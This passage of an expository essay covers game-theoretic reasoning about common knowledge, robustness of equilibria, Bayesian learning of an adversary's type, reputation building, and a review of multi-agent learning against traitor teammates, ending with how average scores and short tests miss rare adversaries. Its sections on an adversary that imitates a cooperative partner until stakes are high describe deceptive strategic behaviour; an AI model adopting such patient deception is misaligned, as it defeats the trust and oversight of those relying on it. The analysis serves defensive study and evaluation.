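Reputation can matter even if every entrant knows that the monopolist is not tough. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that it is enough for entrants to be unsure whether the *other* entrants know this. The monopolist may then fight to impress the others, so even an entrant that knows the truth has reason to stay out. Selten's argument requires the payoffs to be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

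Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed how much can depend on the missing levels of knowledge. In a version of his game with simplified payoffs, Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. A always gives a payoff of 0. B gives 2 if conditions are good and both choose it, and −4 otherwise. So B is worth choosing only if there is at least a 2/3 chance that conditions are good and the other person also chooses B.

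Conditions are bad with probability 0.51 and good with probability 0.49. These figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only Lizzi sees the conditions. If they are good, her computer emails Joanna's, which automatically replies, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Lizzi and Joanna each see how many messages their own computer has sent.

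If conditions are good, Joanna finds out 99% of the time and the computers send 100 messages on average, but neither woman ever chooses B.

1. If conditions are bad, Lizzi chooses A.
2. If Joanna has received nothing, she is 99% sure that conditions are bad, so she chooses A.
3. Suppose Lizzi has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message went missing or Joanna's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because a reply can go missing only if the first message arrived. Joanna therefore chooses A with a probability of at least 50.25%, and Lizzi does too.
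4. Suppose Joanna has received one message and sent one reply, but heard nothing more. Either her reply went missing, so Lizzi is in the position just described, or Lizzi's next message did. The first is again slightly more likely, so Joanna chooses A.

The same step applies after any number of messages, so both women choose A even after 50 confirmations. By then, both know that conditions are good, each knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels. If good conditions were common knowledge, they could both choose B and get 2 each.

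*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, explains which kind of near-certainty would be enough. An event is *common p-belief* if every player believes it with probability at least *p*, believes with probability at least *p* that every player does, and so on without end. This is easier to check using *p-evident* events, which are events that everyone believes with probability at least *p* whenever they happen. If a *p*-evident event E has happened, and everyone believes another event C with probability at least *p* whenever E happens, then C is common *p*-belief.

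In the email game, good conditions can be common *p*-belief only if *p* is at most 0.4975, the probability Lizzi assigns to her message having arrived when she has received no reply. Choosing B requires *p* to be at least 2/3, so Lizzi and Joanna cannot coordinate on it. If a player lost 1 instead of 4 from a failed attempt at B, the requirement would fall to 1/3. Lizzi could then choose B whenever conditions were good, and Joanna could choose it whenever she had received a message.

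### Which equilibria survive rare changes in payoffs?

Bad conditions are not rare in the email game, but Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, study games where unusual payoffs have a very small prior probability. They call a Nash equilibrium *robust* if an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour exists in every game where the payoffs are almost always the original ones.

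Suppose Lizzi and Joanna play the same game in good conditions, except that Joanna has a rare type that always prefers A. The lottery draws a number 0, 1, 2 and so on. The probability of 0 is 0.001, and each later number is 0.1% less likely than the one before. Joanna has the rare type only if the number is 0. She can tell 0 from the other numbers, but cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Lizzi cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on.

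If the number is 0, Joanna chooses A. If Lizzi knows only that it is 0 or 1, she thinks 0 slightly more likely, so she chooses A too. If Joanna knows only that it is 1 or 2, she thinks 1 slightly more likely. She knows that Lizzi would choose A at 1, so she also chooses A. The same reasoning applies to every higher number, so nobody ever chooses B, even though the payoffs are unusual only once in a thousand games. This is called *contagion*.

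Contagion does not work in the opposite direction, from A to B. If Joanna's rare type always prefers B, Lizzi still gives that type a probability of only about one half when the number is 0 or 1. She needs a probability of 2/3 to choose B, so she and everyone else can keep choosing A.

*p-dominance* describes this difference. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) introduced it in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* to explain why a lack of common knowledge sometimes leaves only one equilibrium. An equilibrium is *p*-dominant, for a list of probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, if each player *i*'s action is a best reply whenever *i* believes with probability at least *pᵢ* that all the others will play their equilibrium actions. Each player's threshold is 2/3 for the equilibrium where both choose B and 1/3 for the one where both choose A, because A is a best reply unless the other player chooses B with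 a probability above 2/3.

In the working-paper version of their article, Kajii and Morris (1995) prove that an equilibrium is robust if its thresholds add up to less than one. If at least one player has unusual payoffs with probability ε, some equilibrium of the changed game has everyone playing the original actions with probability at least

1 − ε · (1 − smallest *pᵢ*) / (1 − sum of all *pᵢ*).

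For A, the thresholds add up to 2/3 and the formula gives 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.001, both players choose A at least 99.8% of the time in some equilibrium, whatever the rare types are and whatever the players know about them. For B, the thresholds add up to 4/3, so the formula gives no guarantee.

The 2ε comes from adding up the probabilities of the cases that contagion can reach. A player abandons A only if they think there is at least a 2/3 chance that the other player has abandoned it, so each new set of infected cases can be at most half as likely as the set that caused it. Starting from ε, the total probability of infection is therefore at most ε(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2ε. But a player abandons B once they think there is a 1/3 chance that the other has abandoned it, so each new set can be up to twice as likely as the previous one, and contagion can reach everyone.

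This argument relies on a shared prior. Kajii and Morris give an example in which players have different priors and both consider an event almost certain ex ante, but the event is common *p*-belief only when *p* is very small.

The formula also applies to the trust-or-verify game. The agent trusts if it thinks there is at least a 0.998 probability that the counterpart will behave well, and a cooperative counterpart behaves well whatever the agent does. The thresholds are therefore 0.998 and 0, which makes the guarantee 1 − 500ε. The guarantee reaches zero at ε = 0.002, where the agent stops always trusting.

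At ε = 0.001, the formula guarantees trust and good behaviour in only half of all encounters, although the agent always trusts in the original game. The guarantee is this weak because the agent may have information about whether it faces an adversary. Suppose adversaries always attack, and a warning light comes on in 49% of encounters, including every one with an adversary. When the light is on, the chance of an attack is just over 0.002, so the agent verifies. The agent therefore verifies in 49% of encounters, although only one in a thousand involves an adversary.

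Kajii and Morris show that nearly all games with two players and two actions each have exactly one robust equilibrium. If such a game has two equilibria without randomisation, the robust one is the *risk-dominant* one, whose two thresholds add up to less than one. Safety can therefore matter more than payoff. In Lizzi and Joanna's game, both choosing A is risk-dominant, but it gives each of them a payoff 2 lower than both choosing B.

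With more players or actions, there may be no robust equilibrium. In one of Kajii and Morris's examples, three players stand in a circle and each chooses heads, tails or a safe action that pays 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if the next player chooses the other side, −1 if that player chooses the same side, and 0 if that player plays safe. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone plays safe, and anyone who deviated alone would get 0 instead of 1/4.

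Now suppose one player has a rare type that always chooses heads. Another player who gives this type a probability of at least 2/3 will choose tails, because tails is better than playing safe whenever the probability of heads is above 5/8. The third player, if similarly sure of tails, will choose heads. Kajii and Morris construct a chain of information in which this reasoning extends to each remaining type in turn, so nobody ever plays safe, however small ε is. The argument still holds if the payoffs change slightly.

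Some robust equilibria are robust only on average. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so in equilibrium both choose at random. Kajii and Morris describe a rare type that leads every type of both players to choose a definite side instead of randomising. All four combinations of heads and tails still occur about a quarter of the time each.

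### The order of limits

All of this is consistent with continuity in a fixed finite game. If we take an equilibrium for each small ε, and players' action probabilities converge as ε goes to zero, then the limit is an ex-ante equilibrium of the game with ε = 0. At each small ε, nobody can gain by deviating. Expected payoffs change continuously with ε and the action probabilities, so nobody can gain by deviating in the limit either.

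When there are several such equilibria, the rare type may still rule some out. In the trust-or-verify game, the adversary attacks at every small positive ε, so the ex-ante equilibria at ε = 0 in which it waits are not limits of equilibria as ε approaches 0.

An equilibrium is *strict* if any player who deviated alone would do worse. A strict equilibrium survives small changes in the probabilities of finitely many types, because each player prefers their action by some margin. In the trust-or-verify game without adversaries, trusting is better by 1, so the agent keeps trusting until ε reaches 0.002.

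How small ε has to be depends on the game. In a chain-store game with *N* towns and *b* = 1/2, even the first competitor enters if ε is below (1/2)*ᴺ*, which is about 0.001 for ten towns and 8 × 10⁻³¹ for 100. If we fix the number of towns and let ε go to zero, play approaches Selten's result, because an ordinary monopolist becomes almost certain to acquiesce to the first entrant, and everyone after that enters too. If we fix ε above zero and add towns, entry disappears from almost all of them. Kreps and Wilson calculate that an ordinary monopolist's average payoff per town then approaches *a* for any positive ε, but is 0 when ε is zero.

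The number of possible types plays the same role in contagion. Lizzi and Joanna's lottery had infinitely many numbers, but eleven are enough to eliminate B at ε = 0.001 if each is about 1.85 times as likely as the one before. A player who can't tell two neighbouring numbers apart gives the lower one a probability of 0.35, just above the 1/3 needed to abandon B. As with reputation, a small probability is multiplied by a roughly constant factor at each step, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

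| What can grow | Result if it is fixed and ε goes to zero | Result if ε is fixed and it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an attack on an agent that trusts | the agent always trusts | the agent trusts one time in six |
| Number of towns in the chain-store game | everyone enters and an ordinary monopolist acquiesces | entry disappears except in the last few towns |
| Number of types in the chain of beliefs | both players can choose B | in some games, both always choose A |

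Kajii and Morris prove that if the number of possible states has a fixed limit, every strict equilibrium survives once ε is small enough. The same is true if the players' types are independent, even if there are infinitely many types. Contagion can occur only if a player's own type reveals something about the other player's type. If types are independent, every type of Lizzi assigns the same probability to Joanna's rare type, so none of them can consider it unusually likely.

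### Does the result depend on which rare types we allow?

Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could obtain almost any result by choosing the rare types cleverly, and wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, largely confirmed the suspicion. Under mild conditions, any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player are approximately an equilibrium outcome of a long enough finite game, if the rare type is chosen to suit them.

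This rare type follows a planned path of play as long as everyone else does, and punishes any departure from it. Ordinary players then follow the path too, for the same reason an ordinary monopolist fights. Since an analyst can choose the path, a small probability of such a type may explain cooperation, conflict or nearly anything in between.

In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a related result about beliefs. An action is *rationalisable* if it survives the repeated elimination of actions that are not a best reply to any remaining belief. If every action is dominant under some possible payoffs, then for any rationalisable action of any type, and any finite level of beliefs, there is a type that has almost the same beliefs up to that level and for which that action is the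 only rationalisable one. A theory that selects among rationalisable actions therefore cannot give a prediction that holds for all such nearby types.

One reply is that some conclusions don't require a complete list of rare types. Fudenberg and Levine's bound holds as long as the right committed type has positive probability, even if other rare types are added. This reply is strong when a patient player faces short-lived opponents, but weaker when both players are patient, since each may want to build a different reputation.

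Another reply is to restrict the rare types by what people know. The survey *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 2020) compares several such restrictions. It calls types with the original payoffs "standard" and types that always prefer one action "committed". Committed types become rare in the limit. For each restriction, the table lists the equilibria that survive every choice of rare types satisfying it.

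| Condition on the rare types | Equilibria that survive |
|---|---|
| None, except that they become rare | risk-dominant equilibria, and an equilibrium that is the only *correlated equilibrium* |
| It is almost always common *p*-belief that everyone is standard, with *p* approaching one | all strict equilibria |
| Players' types become independent in the limit | all strict equilibria |

(In a correlated equilibrium, players may base their actions on related private signals, and nobody gains by departing from what their signal recommends.)

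If types are independent before the limit as well, rare committed types have the same effect as the mistakes in Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is perfect exactly when it survives *some* independent set of rare committed types in which every commitment is possible. Surviving *all* such sets is a stricter requirement, and in some games no equilibrium meets it. A claim that an equilibrium "survives rare types" may therefore mean that it survives at least one such set or that it survives all of them.

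Whether the assumptions behind contagion are realistic depends on how people communicate. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result persists with more realistic message timing and with more than two players. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator instead informs both players directly, and they can coordinate on the riskier action if messages rarely fail.

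The mediator would help Lizzi and Joanna a lot. Suppose that in good conditions it sends each of them one message, and each message independently has a 1% chance of going missing. Someone who receives a message is 99% sure that the other has too, and expects 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 from choosing B. The messages give them far fewer levels of knowledge than a long exchange of confirmations would, but nobody who receives one thinks the other is likely to choose A.

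It is also possible that people don't reason through long chains of beliefs. Kajii and Morris doubt that this would make them act as if the payoffs were common knowledge. They suggest a different rule of thumb. If someone has publicly announced the payoffs, people play an efficient or otherwise obvious equilibrium. If not, they choose an action that is part of an equilibrium whatever the details of the players' information. Without an announcement, Lizzi and Joanna would choose A. In the three-player game with the safe action, players couldn't follow the rule without an announcement, because no equilibrium survives every small change in information.

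## Can an agent learn during play that it faces the adversarial type?

An agent can learn that its counterpart is adversarial if it gave that type a positive prior probability and the adversary behaves differently from a cooperative counterpart before doing serious harm. If their behavior is identical until then, the agent has no evidence to learn from. Learning takes time, so suppose the two play the trust-or-verify game for several rounds and the counterpart's type stays the same.

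### How evidence changes a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to *odds*, the probability that the counterpart is adversarial divided by the probability that it is cooperative. Each observation multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, the observation's probability under the adversarial type divided by its probability under the cooperative type.

At ε = 0.001, the odds that the counterpart is adversarial start at 1 to 999. Suppose the agent sees warning signs that are each three times as likely from an adversarial counterpart as from a non-adversarial one. Six signs multiply the odds by 729, which raises the probability of an adversary to 42%, and a seventh raises it to 69%. From a prior of one in a million, it takes 13 signs to pass even odds. The number of signs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so a low prior delays learning but doesn't prevent it. This calculation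 assumes that the signs are independent given the counterpart's type, so seven reports of the same incident would count as one sign.

The agent should verify long before it reaches even odds, because verifying is better whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.002. A single sign raises the probability of an adversary from 0.001 to 0.003, which is enough to justify verifying if adversaries always attack.

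Rounds without a warning sign are evidence too. Suppose a sign appears in 30% of rounds with an adversary and 10% of rounds with a cooperative counterpart. A round without one then multiplies the odds that the counterpart is an adversary by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. An agent facing an adversary now needs nearly 50 rounds, on average, before the evidence makes an adversary more likely than not.

Acting early produces false alarms. With a cooperative counterpart, the product of the likelihood ratios averages 1 however long play lasts, so it can reach 999 for at most one cooperative counterpart in 999, but it can reach 2 for up to half of them. A product of about 2 raises the agent's belief from 0.001 to 0.002, so an agent that starts verifying at the right threshold may verify a large share of its cooperative counterparts at some point. This is still the best policy, because the agent loses far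 less by verifying than it would from a successful attack.

### What the prior leaves out

An agent that assigns the adversarial type a prior probability of ε = 0 will attribute any number of warning signs to chance, because zero odds multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still zero. If it then sees an attack, which a cooperative counterpart never makes, Bayes' rule leaves its posterior undefined because the agent gave the attack zero probability.

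A positive prior on the adversarial type can also fail if the agent rules out the strategy the adversary actually uses. Suppose the agent gives the adversarial type a probability of 0.001 but assumes that adversaries always attack in round 1. If the counterpart behaves well in round 1, the agent's belief drops to zero and stays there, even if the counterpart is an adversary that plans to attack in round 10.

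In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) state a condition, *absolute continuity*, that rules out both failures. Each player in their infinitely repeated games knows its own payoffs and maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs about the others' strategies. Absolute continuity requires that a player's beliefs assign positive probability to every set of possible histories of play that has positive probability under the actual strategies. If this holds for every player, Bayesian updating eventually leads to accurate predictions of future play, and the players end up approximately in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

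An agent that gives the adversary's actual strategy a probability of 0.001 meets the condition, because it considers every event at least a thousandth as likely as it really is. This also limits how often the agent can be badly wrong. The logarithm of the ratio between a history's true probability and the agent's probability for it can never exceed ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Pinsker's inequality, from information theory, then implies that the agent's estimate of the chance of an attack is off by more than 0.1 in at most 345 rounds on average, even if the game never ends. If the prior is one in a million, the limit is 691 rounds.

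None of this limits the harm in those rounds. An adversary that attacks once and behaves well from then on may surprise the agent in only one round, but the agent loses 510 in that round. The agent can also predict accurately without knowing the adversary's type. If an adversary never attacks, the agent will predict its behaviour almost perfectly but may never learn its type.

Economists disagree about how much the theorem achieves. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) interpret absolute continuity as agreement on which events are possible. They give another proof of convergence to clarify its role, and conclude that the result may have little relevance.

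The condition is demanding when the adversary has a continuum of strategies. Suppose an adversary attacks with probability 0.3 in every round, and the agent starts with a uniform prior over all attack probabilities between 0 and 1. In the long run, attacks occur in exactly 30% of rounds, a frequency that has probability zero under the agent's prior. The agent's predictions still converge to 0.3 even though absolute continuity fails, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for accurate prediction. Sandroni (2000) gives what he describes as the first conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for Bayesian updating to lead to Nash equilibrium, using a requirement he calls *almost absolute continuity*.

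### An adversary that acts like a friend

If both types are equally likely to take an action, the likelihood ratio is 1 and observing that action does not change the agent's belief. So if an adversary has imitated a cooperative counterpart perfectly before the round in which it strikes, the agent enters that round assigning the adversarial type the same probability as at the start of play.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies an agent that must decide whether to trust someone who may be a friend or an enemy. The other party can show its reliability only through its actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by being useful. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend for a while. Sobel also describes when it is worthwhile to "cash in" on the reputation.

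Two rounds of the trust-or-verify game are enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose all payoffs in round 2 are four times those in round 1, so a successful attack earns the adversary 5 in round 1 and 20 in round 2. The agent notices any attack, whether or not it was verifying, so an attack in round 1 reveals the adversary. The agent and the adversary then play round 2 as the game with ε = 1, where the agent trusts with probability 1/6 and the adversary's expected payoff is 0.

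At ε = 0.001, the adversary waits in round 1. The agent learns nothing from this, so it still puts the probability of an adversary at 0.001 and trusts again. The adversary then attacks in round 2 and gets 20, compared with 5 if it had attacked in round 1. The agent gets 10 in round 1 and −2,000 in round 2. If the adversary had attacked in round 1, the agent would have lost 500 and then expected about 36 in round 2. Verifying in round 1 would have stopped an attack, but it would not have exposed the waiting adversary, because waiting looks the same as good behaviour.

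At higher values of ε, the agent becomes more cautious and the adversary can't gain as much by waiting.

| | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts in round 1 | always | always | 1 time in 6 |
| Adversary attacks in round 1 | never | 1 time in 3 | 1 time in 5 |
| Agent's belief after no attack | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Agent trusts in round 2 after no attack | always | 3 times in 8 | 1 time in 6 |
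| Adversary attacks in round 2 if it waited | always | always | 1 time in 4 |
| Adversary's total expected payoff | 20 | 5 | 0 |

In the middle column's equilibrium, a third of adversaries attack in round 1 and the rest wait. If they all waited, the agent would enter round 2 with a belief of 0.003 that its counterpart is adversarial, which is high enough to make it cautious. Adversaries would then expect 0 in round 2 and would prefer to attack in round 1. If they all attacked in round 1, the agent would conclude from a quiet round that its counterpart was cooperative, and an adversary that waited could earn 20. When a third attack early, a quiet round lowers the agent's belief to 0.002, where it is indifferent between trusting and verifying. It then trusts with probability 3/8, which makes adversaries indifferent between attacking in round 1 and waiting.

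A quiet round therefore lowers the agent's belief that its counterpart is adversarial only if an adversary might have attacked in that round. At ε = 0.003, a quiet round lowers this belief by a third, but at ε = 0.001 it should have no effect.

An agent that underestimates an adversary's patience can become too confident that it isn't facing one. Suppose it expects an adversary to attack in each round with probability 0.1. After 30 rounds without an attack, the probability it assigns to facing an adversary falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23,600. Even if it were sure that any adversary would attack next, it would verify only if a successful attack would reduce its payoff by at least about 23,600 times as much as verifying would. But if adversaries always wait until round 31 to attack, the probability of facing one is still 1 in 1,000.

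### Spending a reputation

In the two-round game, an adversary reveals its type as soon as it attacks. In many relationships, though, trustworthy parties also sometimes disappoint people, so a single bad act is weak evidence that a party is adversarial.

Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, study a sender who repeatedly advises the public. For example, a health agency may learn each month whether the risk of an infection is high. The public wants to take precautions only when the risk is high, but the agency wants them taken every month. With some probability, the agency is a committed type that always reports a high risk truthfully and raises a false alarm in a fixed share of low-risk months. Otherwise, it chooses its reports freely. After each month, the public learns what the risk was and updates the agency's reputation, which is the public's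 belief that the agency is the committed type.

In the equilibrium that is best for the sender, an agency that is not the committed type but has a very high reputation always raises a false alarm when the risk is low, and the public still follows its advice. Suppose the risk is high in 30% of months, the committed type raises a false alarm in a quarter of low-risk months, and the public is 99% sure that the agency is this type. If that reputation is high enough for the other type to lie in every low-risk month, a warning is still correct about 62% of the time, so the public is better off following it. A false alarm then lowers the agency's reputation only from 99% to 96%, because the committed type might have raised it too.

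When its reputation is low, an agency that can choose whether to tell the truth sometimes does so to improve its standing, but Mathevet and colleagues find that it does so less often as its reputation grows. A good record can therefore make the public more confident in an agency that has less reason to stay honest. This resembles the trust-or-verify game at small ε, where the agent always trusts and the adversary always attacks.

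The public eventually learns the truth. Mathevet and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson, which implies that the freely choosing sender loses its reputation in the very long run. The loss can take so long that it hardly affects the average payoff of a sender that discounts the future.

An agent that controls the stakes may be able to make an adversary reveal itself sooner. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyse a relationship in which one party repeatedly advises another, only the recipient knows how far their interests conflict, and one of the two controls the stakes. If the potential conflict is large, the stakes start small and rise over time in the equilibria they study.

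The trust-or-verify game suggests that starting with small stakes might help if they rise slowly enough that the adversary doesn't gain by waiting. Suppose the agent always trusts until an attack occurs, and the adversary values a payoff in the next round at 80% of the same payoff now. If the stakes rise by 10% each round, an attack in the next round is worth 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 times as much to the adversary as an attack now, so it attacks in the first round, when it can do least harm. If the stakes rise by more than 25% each round, it prefers to wait. Starting small does not expose a sufficiently patient adversary, which will wait until the stakes no longer rise fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

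### Learning agents and a possible traitor

Li and colleagues build this kind of learning into the algorithm that trains their teams of agents. They contrast their work with research on *ad hoc teamwork*, where an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. That research usually assumes the partners share the agent's goals, whereas an adversary's goals conflict with the team's.

In the model, agents share a reward, and each sees only part of the situation. Their types, θ, stay fixed throughout an episode. The agents can use all available information during training, including everyone's types, but during testing each agent has only its own observations and its policy no longer changes.

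*V(θ)* is the team's expected discounted reward from the current situation onwards if the types are θ and any adversary does as much harm as it can. *H* is the history an agent has observed so far. Li and colleagues' two standards for the team's policy are as follows.

- ***Ex ante* robustness**: at every history, the policy maximises Σ *p(θ)* · *V(θ)*, summed over all θ.
- ***Ex interim* robustness**: at every history, the policy maximises Σ *p(θ given H)* · *V(θ)*, summed over all θ.

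Their Proposition 2.3 assumes that there are finitely many types, each with a nonzero prior. Under these assumptions, as time goes to infinity, the *ex interim* policy earns at least as much as the *ex ante* one against the worst-case adversary, whatever the types are. The proof relies on the agent's belief converging to the true types. Once the agent knows the types, it can choose the best policy for them.

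The conclusion holds only in the limit, and the proposition compares only what the policies earn from then on. Suppose an adversary behaves perfectly for 49 rounds of the trust-or-verify game and attacks in round 50. An updating agent knows from round 51 that its counterpart is adversarial, so it may do better than an agent that keeps using the prior. But both agents lose 510 in round 50, and the comparison excludes that loss. The belief also may not converge if the types behave identically, for example when an adversary never attacks.

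To apply Bayes' rule, an agent must know how every type of teammate would behave, which it can't know during testing. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate *belief network* to estimate from an agent's observations which of its teammates are adversarial. The network learns from labelled examples, since the true types are available during training. The agent's policy then takes the network's estimate as an input.

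They tested the method in three games.

- In a simple two-player game lasting 100 rounds, the agents earn a reward for choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. With an adversarial teammate, the most an agent can secure is 50, which it can do by randomising.
- In Level-Based Foraging, four agents on a 12-by-12 grid collect food, and most of them have to work together to succeed. Li and colleagues turned off collisions so that an adversary could not simply block its teammates.
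- In a StarCraft II battle, four units face three opponents. One of the four may be a traitor, which cannot attack its own side but can mislead its teammates.

In the main attack, a new adversary trained against the finished team. Li and colleagues also tried false observations, teammates that acted at random, and adversaries trained against a different algorithm.

They compared their method with five others. Two were ordinary team-learning algorithms, MADDPG and MAPPO. M3DDPG prepares agents for small harmful changes in one another's actions, and RMAAC prepares them for false observations. The fifth was an *ex ante* version of their method without the belief network, and they also included an ideal version that received the true types.

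Averaged over all kinds of attack, the new method's reward exceeded the baselines' by 5.81% in the simple game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. Against the trained adversary, it did about as well as the version that was given the true types. Without an adversary, it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO, so the extra robustness did not seem to reduce cooperation much.

Recordings of the StarCraft battles show how other methods failed. In one, a traitor walked away from the fight and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last one to face three opponents. In another, a traitor advanced as if to help, and two damaged teammates using the *ex ante* method retreated. This left a badly damaged third unit exposed, and the enemy destroyed it at once. With the belief network, healthy units shielded damaged ones, and the team concentrated its fire despite the traitor.

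The trained adversary practised against the finished team, so it could have learned to hide. But the team earns rewards throughout each episode of these games, so a traitor that behaves well for half of it gives up much of the harm it could have done. The match with the ideal version therefore shows that agents can identify adversaries that have to act continually, but not that they could identify one that needs to act only once. The agents were also small networks trained separately for each game, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's language-model agents.

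### What does "ex ante" mean in this comparison?

Li and colleagues' *ex ante* agent keeps its original probabilities for the types, even after seeing evidence that should change them. A classical ex-ante plan, by contrast, can specify different actions for different observations.

Suppose the agent plays the trust-or-verify game once, ε = 0.001, and an adversary would always attack. Before choosing, the agent looks for a warning sign, which appears 30% of the time with an adversary and 10% of the time with a cooperative counterpart.

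| Plan chosen before play | Payoff with a cooperative counterpart | Payoff with an adversary | Ex-ante payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust | 10 | −500 | 9.49 |
| Always verify | 9 | −1 | 8.99 |
| Verify only after a sign | 9.9 | −350.3 | 9.54 |

The best ex ante plan is to verify only after a sign. An agent with updated beliefs would do the same, because a sign raises the probability of an adversary from 0.001 to 0.003. Under Li and colleagues' *ex ante* definition, the agent would still use 0.001 after seeing the sign, so it would trust.

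This also holds for longer games, by the same argument that connected ex-ante and interim equilibrium, with histories in place of types. An ex-ante optimal plan therefore makes the best use of the evidence after every history that can occur. The two classical equilibria do not differ in how the agent uses information during play, which is the source of the gap between Li and colleagues' two standards.

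The experiments may not isolate the effect of updating either. The published settings list a policy network without memory for all the MAPPO-based methods, while the belief network is recurrent, meaning that it carries information from one step to the next. The *ex ante* version has no belief network, so it seems to have had no way to remember how its teammates had behaved. Some of the improvement may come from adding memory. One could test this by giving the *ex ante* version a recurrent policy and training it on the average reward, without also training it to estimate types. If that policy learned to recognise traitors, it would be much closer to a classical ex-ante optimal plan.

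### Adversaries at their natural frequency

Half of Li and colleagues' training episodes contained an adversary, with each agent equally likely to be chosen. In the worst-case tests, each agent was attacked in turn, so every episode contained an adversary. These test scores therefore measure how well a team copes when an adversary is certain to be present, not how well it would do if one appeared once in a thousand episodes.

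Because half of the training episodes contain an adversary, the belief network's estimates also reflect that frequency. If only one episode in a thousand contains an adversary in actual play, the odds implied by those estimates will be 999 times too high. An estimate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

Training on common adversaries is still useful, because at a frequency of one in a thousand the network would have very few examples to learn from. The designer can correct the network's estimates by dividing the odds of an adversary by 999, provided that adversaries behave the same way at both frequencies. In the trust-or-verify game with an adversary that always attacks, the agent should verify whenever the uncorrected estimate exceeds about two-thirds. Without the correction, it would verify whenever the estimate exceeded 0.2%,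 and so would check many more cooperative counterparts than it should.

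## What does an average score say about play against a rare adversary?

An average score can show which of two agents does better in a given population, but it barely reflects how either plays against an adversary that is rare in that population. In the trust-or-verify game at ε = 0.001, an agent that always trusts has a higher average than one that always verifies, even though it loses 500 points whenever it meets an attacking adversary. Evaluators can measure play against adversaries separately and weight the results afterwards. Choosing the adversary is the hard part, because an agent that withstands every known attack may still lose to a new one.

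### Agents with nearly equal averages

Suppose three agents with fixed policies play the game at ε = 0.001, and every adversary attacks. One agent always trusts and one always verifies. The third, a nervous agent, verifies every adversary but also half of its cooperative counterparts.

| Agent | Score with cooperative counterparts | Conditional score against adversaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
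| Trusting | 10 | −500 | 9.49 |
| Verifying | 9 | −1 | 8.99 |
| Nervous | 9.5 | −1 | 9.49 |

The averages rank the trusting and verifying agents correctly for this population. Because adversaries are so rare, verifying saves fewer points against them than it loses with everyone else.

The trusting and nervous agents' averages differ by only 0.0005. Someone who saw only these averages could not tell which agent would lose 500 points to an adversary. As with the δ/*p* bound on a rare type's regret, a small difference in the average can accompany a difference 1/ε times as large in the score conditional on facing an adversary. If ε rose to 0.01, the trusting agent would average 4.90 and the nervous one 9.40.

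### How many episodes does a test need?

These averages are exact, but an evaluator usually has to estimate them from a sample. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the result depends mostly on how many happen to include an adversary.

| Adversaries in 1,000 episodes | Probability | Trusting agent's average | Verifying agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 37% | 9.49 | 8.99 |
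| 2 | 18% | 8.98 | 8.98 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 8.47 or less | 8.97 or less |

If no adversary appears in the sample, the trusting agent scores exactly 10 every time. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, even though the sample contains no information about play against adversaries.

The probability of meeting no adversary in *n* episodes is (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. At ε = 0.001, a test needs about 2,995 episodes for a 95% chance of including at least one adversary. One meeting would be enough to identify the trusting agent, since it always loses to an attacker, but not to estimate its average payoff well. The trusting agent's payoff has a standard deviation of about 16.1, because one episode in a thousand lies 510 points below the rest. Reducing the standard error of the mean to 0.25, half the gap between the trusting and verifying agents, takes roughly 4,160 episodes. Even at that length,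 about 3% of tests contain enough adversaries to put the verifying agent ahead.

The *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no failures have been observed. If each episode fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* episodes drops below 5% when *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After *n* episodes without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

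For the trusting agent, 1,000 clean episodes put an upper limit of 0.3% on the attack rate, but trusting is justified only if the rate is below 0.2%. Lowering the limit to 0.2% takes about 1,500 clean episodes, and at ε = 0.001 only 22% of tests that long are clean. The rule also limits only how often failures happen, so an evaluator still has to measure how much harm each one does.

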